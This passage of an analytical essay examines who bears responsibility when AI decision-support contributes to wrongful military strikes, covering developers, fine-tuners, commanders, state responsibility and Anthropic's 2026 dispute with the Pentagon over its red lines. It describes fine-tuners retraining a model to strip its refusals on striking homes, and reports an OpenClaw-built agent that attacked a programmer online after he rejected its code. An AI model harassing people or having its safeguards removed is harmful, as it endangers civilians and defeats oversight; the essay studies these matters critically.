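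Developers have also become easier to replace. Bloomberg reported in March that until recently Anthropic had supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. By June, Stanley was describing Grok as one of four models able to support national security work, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. The first developer to supply the military therefore has a weaker argument that somebody else would do so, and may also make it easier for others to follow by showing that the arrangement works.

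### An open model for the military

In November 2024, the American company Scale AI adapted Llama 3, whose weights Meta had published, into a military product called Defense Llama. Drinkall lists its functions as suggesting courses of action, analysing adversaries and strategic planning. These are the uses Scale AI built it for, and the list is not evidence that anyone has chosen a target with it.

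Meta removed its ban on military use in 2024, and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, reports in *When algorithms go to war* that Meta now cooperates with Scale AI, Anduril and Palantir. Unlike a developer that only publishes weights, one that works directly with defence firms can question its partners and refuse them, so its responsibility resembles that of a developer with an ordinary contract. Shortly before Scale AI announced Defense Llama, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model, in breach of Meta's terms.

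### The layered-intent framework

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility among the people who shape an AI system. Hilbert starts from the fact that every machine-learning system has an objective that somebody chose, then follows human decisions through five stages. He calls these stages layers, but they differ from the five layers of the supply chain. The last column of the table applies his stages to military use.

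| Stage | What people decide | Who decides in the military chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The objective the system learns to pursue | Model developer |
| 1 | Training data, and corrections to the model's behaviour | Model developer, and a fine-tuner that retrains the model |
| 2 | Prompts, safeguards, users and setting | Fine-tuner |
| 3 | The particular request | Operator |
| 4 | Whether to check the result and respond to harm | Operator |

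Responsibility at each stage depends on how specifically the person intended the harmful output. Hilbert compares someone who makes a die that can land only one way, and so knows what will come up, with someone who makes a fair die and chooses only the range of results. The maker of the fair die is still responsible for a foreseeable bad result, for example if rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage. A language model is like a die with an astronomical number of sides. Courts should therefore ask whether a decision is attributable to a party, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and how much of the responsibility the party should bear.

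Hilbert's framework has a clear rule for developers and fine-tuners. If someone downstream strips the safety guardrails from a model they reach through the developer's interface, the developer's liability falls and the deployer's or user's rises. Hilbert wrote the framework for American lawsuits, such as those over chatbots and suicide, so applying it to targeting stretches it. It also doesn't cover chip makers and cloud hosts, which choose no objective and write no prompts, so it can't be used to grade the responsibility of Microsoft's engineers for adapting storage to an intelligence unit.

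Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to recommend strikes on homes unless the user supplies evidence of military use. The model later recommends striking the apartment building without such evidence. This could have happened in three ways.

The fine-tuner removes the refusal by retraining the model on a few hundred examples in which it recommends homes without asking questions. Hilbert's rule, which reduces the developer's liability for such changes, is largely right here because the fine-tuner knew what the refusal was for and deliberately removed it. But customers often retrain a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can test the result. If the original refused 190 of 200 test requests and the retrained version refuses six, the developer could have discovered the change with an hour of testing. Hilbert accepts that a company remains liable if its safeguards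 were inadequate, and a safeguard that any paying customer can remove with the developer's own tools looks inadequate. His rule therefore reduces the developer's liability where the developer has the most control. It would be better to reduce it only for changes the developer could not reasonably have noticed.

When a developer removes a refusal because an army asks, no responsibility moves downstream, since the developer made the change itself. By Hilbert's own principle, the developer's responsibility increases, because it has chosen a specific behaviour for a specific customer rather than a general range of behaviour. Removing a refusal is not always wrong. An army needs a model that will discuss explosives, just as a public health agency needs one that will discuss toxins. Removing a check on strikes against homes is much harder to justify, and the developer can learn something about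 the customer from the request. The developer should at least ask what will replace the refusal, such as a second officer who reviews the evidence.

Shares of responsibility are a poor guide to blame here, though courts need them to divide damages. One party's share can rise only if another's falls, but when a developer removes a check at a fine-tuner's request, both are more to blame than if the check had stayed.

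**The developer publishes the weights, and a stranger removes the model's refusal.** The stranger is responsible for the removal, and the developer may never learn of it. Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could move responsibility for open models from the developer to those who deploy and use them. But warnings work well when they protect the person who reads them, such as the buyer of a ladder. A warning in a licence would not protect the people in the apartment building, who never see it, and the commander in variant B would ignore it.

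When the developer published the weights, it knew that somebody would remove the refusals and that it could never take the weights back. It therefore has to justify publishing them by what the model added to publicly available tools and by the good that people would do with it. If equally capable open models were already available, publishing may have made little difference to any army. If the model was the first that could plan strikes well, the developer took a much greater risk with strangers' lives. Either way, it is less closely linked to any particular strike than a developer that removed the refusals for a named unit.

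Families suing over a strike would have trouble proving which of these happened. Hilbert proposes two remedies for similar problems in civil cases. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts could presume it was defective until the company shows it took adequate care. Where many companies contributed, courts could borrow from American pollution-cleanup law and make each company prove that its share was smaller. Both would help the families, but in a military case the evidence that would clear a careful company may be on a classified network. Unless the government let the company use that evidence, the company could be held liable because it had no right to reveal a secret.

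### The case for blaming the fine-tuner most

Among the companies upstream of the operator, the fine-tuner usually bears the most moral responsibility. It cannot defend itself by saying that its product is general-purpose, because its contract states the purpose. It deals with the army directly, its design choices are the closest to the officer's decision, and it often maintains the product after delivery. Lepora and Goodin's formula, the grades of material cooperation and Hilbert's stages all support this conclusion.

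Having more to answer for does not necessarily mean being more to blame, however. A fine-tuner that tests its product on difficult cases, shows officers how old the evidence is and refuses to supply careless units may be able to justify its conduct well, while a developer that sold to the same ministry without asking any questions may not. A fine-tuner's stated military purpose does not by itself imply wrongdoing either, because military uses vary widely. Maven, for example, brings together intelligence that commanders need to conduct lawful operations and avoid hitting civilians.

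The developer may also know about a fault that the fine-tuner cannot find. When Amodei proposed limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, he said they came from Anthropic's understanding of its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Suppose a developer's tests show that its model often treats old satellite images as current, but the developer doesn't tell its customers. The fine-tuner tests its product carefully, but the army has given it only recent images, so it doesn't find the fault. In variant A the officer then approves the strike because of an old image. The developer is more to blame than the fine-tuner, even though the fine-tuner's advertising was almost entirely about war and the developer's never mentioned it.

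The army may make some of the fine-tuner's choices by supplying the data and dictating the confidence threshold. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a firm that follows someone else's plan contributes less than one that helped write it. But the firm still knows what the specification will do. If the army orders a threshold at which one entry in five is wrong, the firm can object, show the error rate on the screen, or decline the work.

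Sometimes there is no fine-tuner. PAX reports that Alphabet, OpenAI and SpaceX have contracts for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. An officer with direct access to a general model can paste in intelligence reports and ask which buildings look like command posts. Models can now also write much of the software for a targeting tool on request, with the army's own staff choosing the data and the threshold. The operator then takes on the fine-tuner's role and the responsibility that comes with it. The developer becomes the only outside company that shaped the system's behaviour, and it can no longer expect a specialist firm to add the safeguards it left out.

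## Operators, commanders and states

The laws of war place the main duty on the people who use a targeting tool to attack, whoever built it. The First Additional Protocol imposes the duties to verify targets and to avoid excessive civilian harm on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This makes sense because they have information that no supplier has. Only someone who knows the battle plan can estimate the military advantage of a strike, and only someone with the latest intelligence can tell that a family has moved back into a building.

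In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) apply the rule to a fictional case from a toolkit that a British defence laboratory helped to write. A commander orders an urgent strike recommended by a decision-support system. The system's information about civilian movements is flawed, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm.

If the commander expected no civilian harm, he could lawfully rely on the system if it could verify targets to the legal standard and he knew of nothing else that made relying on it unreasonable. Otherwise his staff had to check its output by hand, which removes much of the speed the army bought it for. If he relied on the system without meeting those conditions or having its output checked, his decision was "no better than flipping a coin". If he expected some civilian harm, he also had to judge whether it was excessive. No formula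 can make that judgment, so he at least had to understand the system's reasoning and accept it as his own.

The system in the toolkit gave no warning that its data were uncertain. Sari and Evans agree that this was bad design, but say that it "does not in any way diminish the commander's obligations". The commander does not have to test the software and may reasonably rely on other people's tests. In variant A of the invented strike, a few seconds' review might be enough if the army had tested the system on similar buildings and found it reliable, but the officer needed to check more carefully if nobody had done so.

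### Command responsibility

A commander can also be guilty of crimes that he neither ordered nor assisted. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible if:

1. forces under his effective control committed a crime because he failed to control them properly;
2. he knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
3. he did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish it, or to report it for investigation.

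"Should have known" is a lower standard than the International Criminal Court applies to accomplices, but the third condition can still protect a distant commander. In 2016 the court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba for murders, rapes and looting by his troops in the Central African Republic. Its appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate crimes in another country.

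In variant B, the general above the commander could bear command responsibility if he kept receiving reports of strikes on occupied homes and did nothing. Suppliers rarely bear it, because they do not command the troops. In variant A, the officer's honest mistake is not a war crime under the Rome Statute, and the software is not a subordinate who can commit one, so there is no crime for which his superiors could bear command responsibility.

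Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility because the machine, its developers and its operators share the decision, and no single actor is definitively responsible. But the doctrine does not require a single responsible actor, since it applies to a superior in addition to whoever committed the crime.

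Militaries also hold commanders to a stricter standard than courts do. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The Navy relieves her of command anyway, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. This is a useful model for mistakes involving AI, because a military can remove an officer for putting an untested tool into service even if it cannot prove that he intended harm.

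### Twenty seconds per target

Software that supports a decision can leave the person making it with less knowledge and control. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* cites a +972 Magazine report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets. An anonymous source told the magazine that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify terrorists and says that its analysts examine targets independently.

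An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could approve 1,440 in an eight-hour shift, compared with 16 if he spent half an hour on each. If one target in 20 is wrong, he will review 72 wrong targets per shift at the faster rate, with little chance of spotting them. Because 19 out of 20 targets are correct, he will also learn that checking is usually a waste of time. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust a machine too much, and a fairly accurate system may encourage it more than an inaccurate one.

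An officer who has 20 seconds to verify each target because his superior demands a thousand targets a day has a partial excuse. He still knows he is not verifying anything, but he did not choose the pace and may face punishment for slowing down. The superior had time to think about the pace and chose it, so he is more to blame. Investigators may disagree. Bo describes research on aviation accidents which found that people kept blaming the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Filler expects something similar in armies, where senior leaders can say they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent an error, and the blame falls on whoever pressed the button.

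*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress set a minimum decision time for lethal attacks by autonomous weapons. A similar rule for decision-support systems would slow approvals but wouldn't limit how many strikes an officer has to review. If 30 strikes come up for approval together and the officer must wait ten minutes before approving them, that still leaves an average of only 20 seconds of attention for each.

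### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that when a machine makes the decision, there may be nobody at all to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias gave this problem its name in 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasons as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
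2. A manufacturer controls how an ordinary machine works, and the operating manual passes that control to the operator by setting out what the machine will do.
3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its own behaviour, so neither of them can predict or control it.
4. Therefore nobody has enough control over some of its actions, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

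One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. Matthias thinks society cannot do without such machines, so he does not conclude that people should stop building them.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, does draw that conclusion for weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. His argument is:

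1. A war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. To kill people without this is to treat them "like vermin".
2. The only candidates in this case are the designers, the officer who sent the aircraft, and the machine.
3. The designers are not responsible, because they built the machine to make its own choices.
4. The officer is not responsible, because he could not control those choices.
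5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow accepts that an army could decide to hold the officer responsible. The drawback, he says, is that officers would sometimes be held responsible for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

### Replies to the gap

The third step in Matthias's argument is the weakest, because people are responsible for taking risks as well as for causing particular harms. The maker of the lift cannot predict that it will strand this executive today, but can predict roughly how often it will strand somebody. Matthias says that this statistical fact is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because it does not guarantee against errors. But an officer who knows that a weapon picks the wrong target one time in 20 can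 decide whether to use it, even though he cannot say which strike will go wrong.

Simpson and Müller (2015) argue against Sparrow's claims about the designers and the officer in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. Children abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda may be too young to be fully responsible for the killings they carried out, but Joseph Kony, who led the group, is responsible, along with the adults who helped him arm the children. In the same way, an officer who sends out a machine that is not competent to decide whom to kill is responsible for what it does.

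Simpson and Müller accept that a different gap remains, and they compare it to a bridge collapse. Engineers design a bridge to withstand a reasonable range of conditions. If it collapses within that range, the engineer, the inspector or the driver of an overloaded truck is at fault, but if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is. Simpson and Müller think an autonomous weapon could meet a similar standard if it distributes the risks of war fairly. But people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while civilians near a target usually get only the risk. The standard for weapons should therefore be strict, and the army should not set it alone.

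Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. A general who did this would have a strong reason to test the weapon thoroughly, and victims' families would know whom to ask for an explanation. But accepting responsibility would not make the general guilty of a crime he could not have foreseen, so the proposal fills only part of the responsibility gap.

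### The exchange over Heller

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, defended autonomous weapons in a 2023 article. According to Bo's summary, he argued that war already has an accountability gap, because civilians can die without anyone committing a crime, as when a missile malfunctions or a soldier honestly mistakes a car for a tank. He thought this gap was a reason to object to autonomous weapons only if they widened it, and he expected them to make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

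Bo denies that the existing gap is inevitable. People in a targeting process often call a series of careless steps a "mistake", though someone could have corrected each one. She also thinks that comparing humans with machines misses how armies use AI, since people choose the training data and the software shapes what people decide. She wants the law to focus on who knowingly took which risks. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object more broadly that machines have no conception of the value of a life.

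Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers both replies. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where it follows the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. That may happen soon at sea, but perhaps never in crowded cities. He asks what the moral objection is if the weapon's unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable ones: "Does that matter to a dead civilian?" He thinks deferring to a machine is a problem only when the machine is wrong, and that the danger when it is right is that people will ignore it.

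Heller is right that a weapon that kills fewer civilians is better, other things being equal. But his closing answer hardly addresses accountability, where Bo's case is stronger. Suppose soldiers hit 10 wrong targets in every 100, and nobody is to blame for six of them. A system hits five wrong targets in every 100, and nobody is to blame for any of the five. The number of wrong strikes with nobody to blame falls from six to five. If the system also lets the army strike 1,000 targets in the time it used to take to strike 100, it hits 50 wrong targets. Whoever decided to strike ten times as often should have to explain those 50.

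### Why decision support leaves less of a gap

Sparrow says that requiring a human to approve each use of force avoids his dilemma, at least for some time, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as the pace of battle increases. Matthias similarly concedes that if a human expert checked each diagnosis made by a lung cancer machine, the expert could take responsibility for it, but the machine is meant for places that have no experts. An army that uses decision support does have officers who could check its output.

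Matthias's argument also depends on machines continuing to learn while in use. A model on a classified network normally changes only when the developer delivers a new version, and the army can test that version before relying on it. If the fine-tuner keeps retraining the product during a war, the argument becomes somewhat stronger, but the fine-tuner has then chosen to sell a product that the army cannot test properly.

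When an officer's approval is only a formality, the real decision belongs to whoever arranged for the system's list to go through almost unread. That person may be hard to identify but is still responsible. Responsible Statecraft reports that Laurie Blank, of Emory University, uses "temporal accountability collapse" for errors that enter a model during training, years before anyone dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to explain afterwards what happened. The remedy is to keep better records, and Filler points out that software can record the information it used more reliably than a tired officer can remember it.

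Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements leave nobody who could answer for the harm, however hard investigators try. Their main example is an agent, built with the open-source software OpenClaw, that attacked a volunteer programmer online after he rejected its code. The agent was the only party anyone could identify, because its owner stayed anonymous. An army, by contrast, knows who was on duty, so if nobody answers for a strike, the army probably does not want to name them.

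### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act otherwise, rather than assign all responsibility to the official at the top or to the government as a whole.

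Commanders and companies often talk as if the amount of responsibility were fixed, so that more for the developer means less for the commander. Sparrow relies on a version of this idea when he says that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. The idea does hold for damages that a court divides and for Shapley values. Upstream faults can also give the commander a valid excuse, for example when the developer hid a defect that the commander should have been told about.

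When ten soldiers in a firing squad all shoot a prisoner they know to be innocent, they do not divide a fixed sum of responsibility among themselves. If they did, adding 90 more soldiers would reduce each one's share from a tenth to a hundredth, and an officer could make his men nearly innocent by ordering enough of them to fire. That is absurd, since each soldier does the same thing whatever the size of the squad. Their guilt also does not pass to the officer who gave the order.

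Members of a supply chain, unlike those of a firing squad, do different things, so the firing squad example may prove too little. The following cases therefore use variant A, in which the fine-tuner's system presents an old satellite image as a current one.

| What the fine-tuner did | What the officer did | Fine-tuner's blame | Officer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested carefully and missed the fault | Checked carefully and could not have noticed | Little or none | Little or none |
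| Knew of the fault and hid it | Checked carefully and could not have noticed | High | Little or none |
| Found the fault and warned the army clearly | Ignored the warning | Little or none | High |
| Knew of the fault and hid it | Saw that the image was old and did not care | High | High |

The total blame varies from almost nothing to a great deal. The fine-tuner's blame rises from the first row to the second, but the officer's stays the same because he did and knew the same things in both. His blame changes only when his own knowledge or conduct does. More blame upstream therefore does not by itself reduce the commander's, although a lie that makes a supplier guilty may also excuse the commander.

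The opposite worry is that if everyone is responsible, nobody will feel responsible. Bo quotes the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how this happens in an air strike. The analyst thinks the commander pressed him for a low estimate of casualties, and the commander thinks he acted on good information. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026), a strongly partisan critique of Israel's conduct, calls shared but diffused responsibility "a mechanism of evasion". These are fair warnings about how people behave, but they do not show that responsibility shrinks when people share it. The best protection is to give named people specific tasks before the strike.

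### Engineers inside a company

Thompson's approach also suits the employees of a supplier. Suppose the company that fine-tuned the targeting system has 200 employees. Dividing its blame by 200 would be a mistake for the same reason as dividing the firing squad's. Someone who maintains the payroll software bears almost no blame, while the engineer who lowered the confidence threshold may bear a great deal.

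An engineer's responsibility depends on what she knew, what she could change and what she stood to lose by objecting. If she discovers that the system confuses apartment buildings with command posts, her first duty is to tell someone who can stop its release. If her manager tells her to say nothing, she should at least refuse to sign off the test results, since her signature would help deceive the army. Whether she must also resign or go to the authorities is harder to say, and depends on how many people are at risk and whether anyone else is likely to act. Radeljić includes engineers among those with professional responsibility for military AI, but an engineer on a work visa who would have to leave the country if she lost her job has more of an excuse than her chief executive.

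Engineers can usually do little alone, but they can act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System. Google decided not to renew the contract. An engineer who says her objection would make no difference should therefore ask whether her colleagues would join her.

Sari and Evans warn that suppliers' employees may also be criminally liable under British law if they aid a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, such as knowingly launching a disproportionate attack.

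### Who should make the system lawful?

Governments and companies disagree about who should make sure an army can use a system lawfully. Private companies are not parties to the Geneva Conventions, and Sari and Evans find almost no international rules requiring them to design only lawful systems. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to review new weapons, but not weapons that a company develops independently with its own money. Start-ups now often build a product before looking for a military customer. The British defence ministry may then have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system that breaks the law.

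Sari and Evans therefore want the ministry to work out exactly what the law requires, explain this to companies in detail, and involve them early. The ministry is far from doing so. Its main guidance on military AI devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law.

Bruun and Goussac, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also want lawyers involved at the design stage, but they warn in a 2026 post on the ICRC's blog that states may come to trust their suppliers too much. Companies rarely claim expertise in the laws of war, and the subject is largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of Palantir, Anduril, Anthropic and others. Even a well-designed system can contribute to violations if an army uses it in the wrong place or with untrained staff. Bruun and Goussac want states to be able to test suppliers' claims independently.

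Their evidence about expertise is thin, since a company may employ lawyers without advertising for them. But the warning is sound, and it complements Sari and Evans's proposal. Detailed requirements do little good if only the supplier checks that the system meets them. A ministry that cannot test a system has no good basis for telling its officers, who will have only minutes to decide, that they may rely on it.

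### The responsibility of states

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. The general rules, set out in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, do not normally require proof that anyone had a guilty mind. In variant A, if the officer failed to take feasible precautions, his state has broken the law although he has committed no war crime. The state must stop the violation, make reparation, and where necessary guarantee that it will not happen again, for example by withdrawing the system until it has been fixed. A state that chose to use a machine would still have to answer for a breach even if no individual could be blamed for the machine's mistake.

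A company's conduct can also count as the state's. Sari and Evans explain that if a supplier acts on a ministry's instructions or under its direction or control, the ministry must ensure that the supplier's work complies with the laws of war.

State responsibility is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so the families of the people in the apartment building cannot bring one themselves. They usually depend on their own government to act for them, and that government may have lost the war.

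A state can also be responsible for helping another state break the law. Article 16 of the 2001 articles applies if the helper knows the circumstances of the wrongful act and the act would also be unlawful if the helper committed it. Lawyers disagree about whether the helper must also intend to assist the wrongful act, as they do about individual accomplices. The International Court of Justice considered a related question in 2007, when Bosnia accused Serbia of complicity in the genocide at Srebrenica. Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb army for years, but the court found no conclusive proof that Serbia had supplied aid in full awareness that the genocide was about to happen. The court did find that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the genocide.

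Suppose an ally runs the targeting system and sends a list of buildings to the commander's army every morning. At first the ally has no reason to expect unlawful strikes. After several reports that the commander attacks occupied homes, it knows how its lists are being used, and if it keeps sending them, it may share responsibility for the next strike. This does not reduce the responsibility of the commander's state.

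States disagree about how much further the duty goes. The Geneva Conventions require each state to "ensure respect" for them. The International Court of Justice reads this as covering violations by other states, but Britain accepts only a duty to ensure respect by people and companies within its own jurisdiction, which includes its AI companies. Britain's export rules also require it to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the goods to commit serious violations. If it licenses a targeting system for a unit like the commander's, the officials who approved the export will need to justify it on grounds other than the company's wish to sell.

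## What AI laboratories should permit, refuse and monitor

A company with a government license to export a targeting system still has to decide whether it should sell the system, and on what terms. If a customer does wrong, an AI laboratory's responsibility depends mainly on how much it contributed, what it knew or should have known, and whether it shared the customer's purpose. The laboratory can affect all three long before any strike, though it has to give something up to do so.

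### Choosing customers

A laboratory that refuses to supply an army contributes nothing to what that army does, so choosing customers is the most thorough way to limit its contribution. The laboratory also has the most influence before it delivers anything, when it can ask how the army behaved in its last war, whether the army investigates its own strikes and publishes the results, which units will use the model, and whether anyone independent can inspect the network. If the army has not fought recently, the laboratory can still ask who trains its officers in the laws of war and what happened to the last officer who broke them.

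These checks take time and lose the laboratory some sales, and it will sometimes turn away an army that would have behaved well. If the laboratory learns from them that one unit has a bad record and sells to that unit anyway, it is more to blame than a firm that asked and found nothing. In variant B the checks would probably expose the commander, because his unit has already struck occupied homes. If the ministry agrees to exclude him, the laboratory can supply the rest of the army.

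A laboratory's purpose depends partly on how it earns its money. A price per target, or a sales bonus based on the number of targets, gives it a financial stake in unlawful strikes. A flat yearly fee is safer because it removes that motive, though it may bring in less revenue.

### What a red line can do

A red line is a supplier's ban on a particular use, whatever the customer wants. It reduces the laboratory's contribution to that use only if the customer obeys it or the laboratory can enforce it. On a classified network, the laboratory has to rely on the army's word that it is complying. A red line is also some evidence of the laboratory's purpose, since a company that risks a contract to forbid a use presumably does not want it to happen.

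A ban on unlawful strikes in a laboratory's contract adds little, because a commander who ignores the law will probably ignore the contract too. Bans are more useful against lawful uses that the model performs badly, or wrongful uses that legislators have not yet addressed. They also have to be precise enough for military lawyers to work out in advance what they cover, so that officers don't have to guess or call the supplier when deciding whether to strike.

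The usual cost of a red line is a lost sale. In 2026 two red lines cost Anthropic a good deal more than that.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out a largely undisputed history. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

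In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

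The Pentagon also objected to how the restrictions might work in practice. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that he would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, he was right to object, because having to call a software company for an exception during a battle is a bad arrangement.

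Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

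The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Formal designations followed in early March under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose product someone might use to spy on or sabotage its systems. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close here".

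### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about why the government had acted.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | Appeal court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Procurement law for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
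| Did Anthropic fit? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Should have come before the penalty | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Set aside this designation and the wider bans | Left this designation in place |

By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models through a back door and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech. She also thought a real fear of sabotage was inconsistent with the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.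 She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The government's worry about opacity deserves a better answer than it got in court. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. This is true of every supplier's model, so it is a reason to test them all rather than exclude one. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

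The appeal judges in Washington gave that uncertainty much more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted for the majority that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive.

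Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she reasoned that because "manipulate" appears in the act alongside words like "sabotage", it should mean something deceptive, not the open enforcement of a contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. This is a strong objection, because developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, and the majority's reading would let officials treat almost any such refusal as a risk. The act does require the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but this requirement has little force if a court defers to him on both findings.

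On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the notice Congress required, that it received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, and that his own words show retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements suggest it had other threats in mind. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed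 rulings that favoured the executive.

The designation under the 2018 act still stands. Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In April the appeal judges described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The harm may extend beyond the Pentagon's own contracts, since lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

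### What the two red lines leave out

Anthropic's red lines on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans would not have prevented the hypothetical strike. An officer approves the strike, however hastily, so it is not autonomous warfare, and the people in the building are not Americans under surveillance. The surveillance line also would not cover a foreign intelligence agency that recorded millions of non-Americans' phone calls, as Unit 8200 allegedly did.

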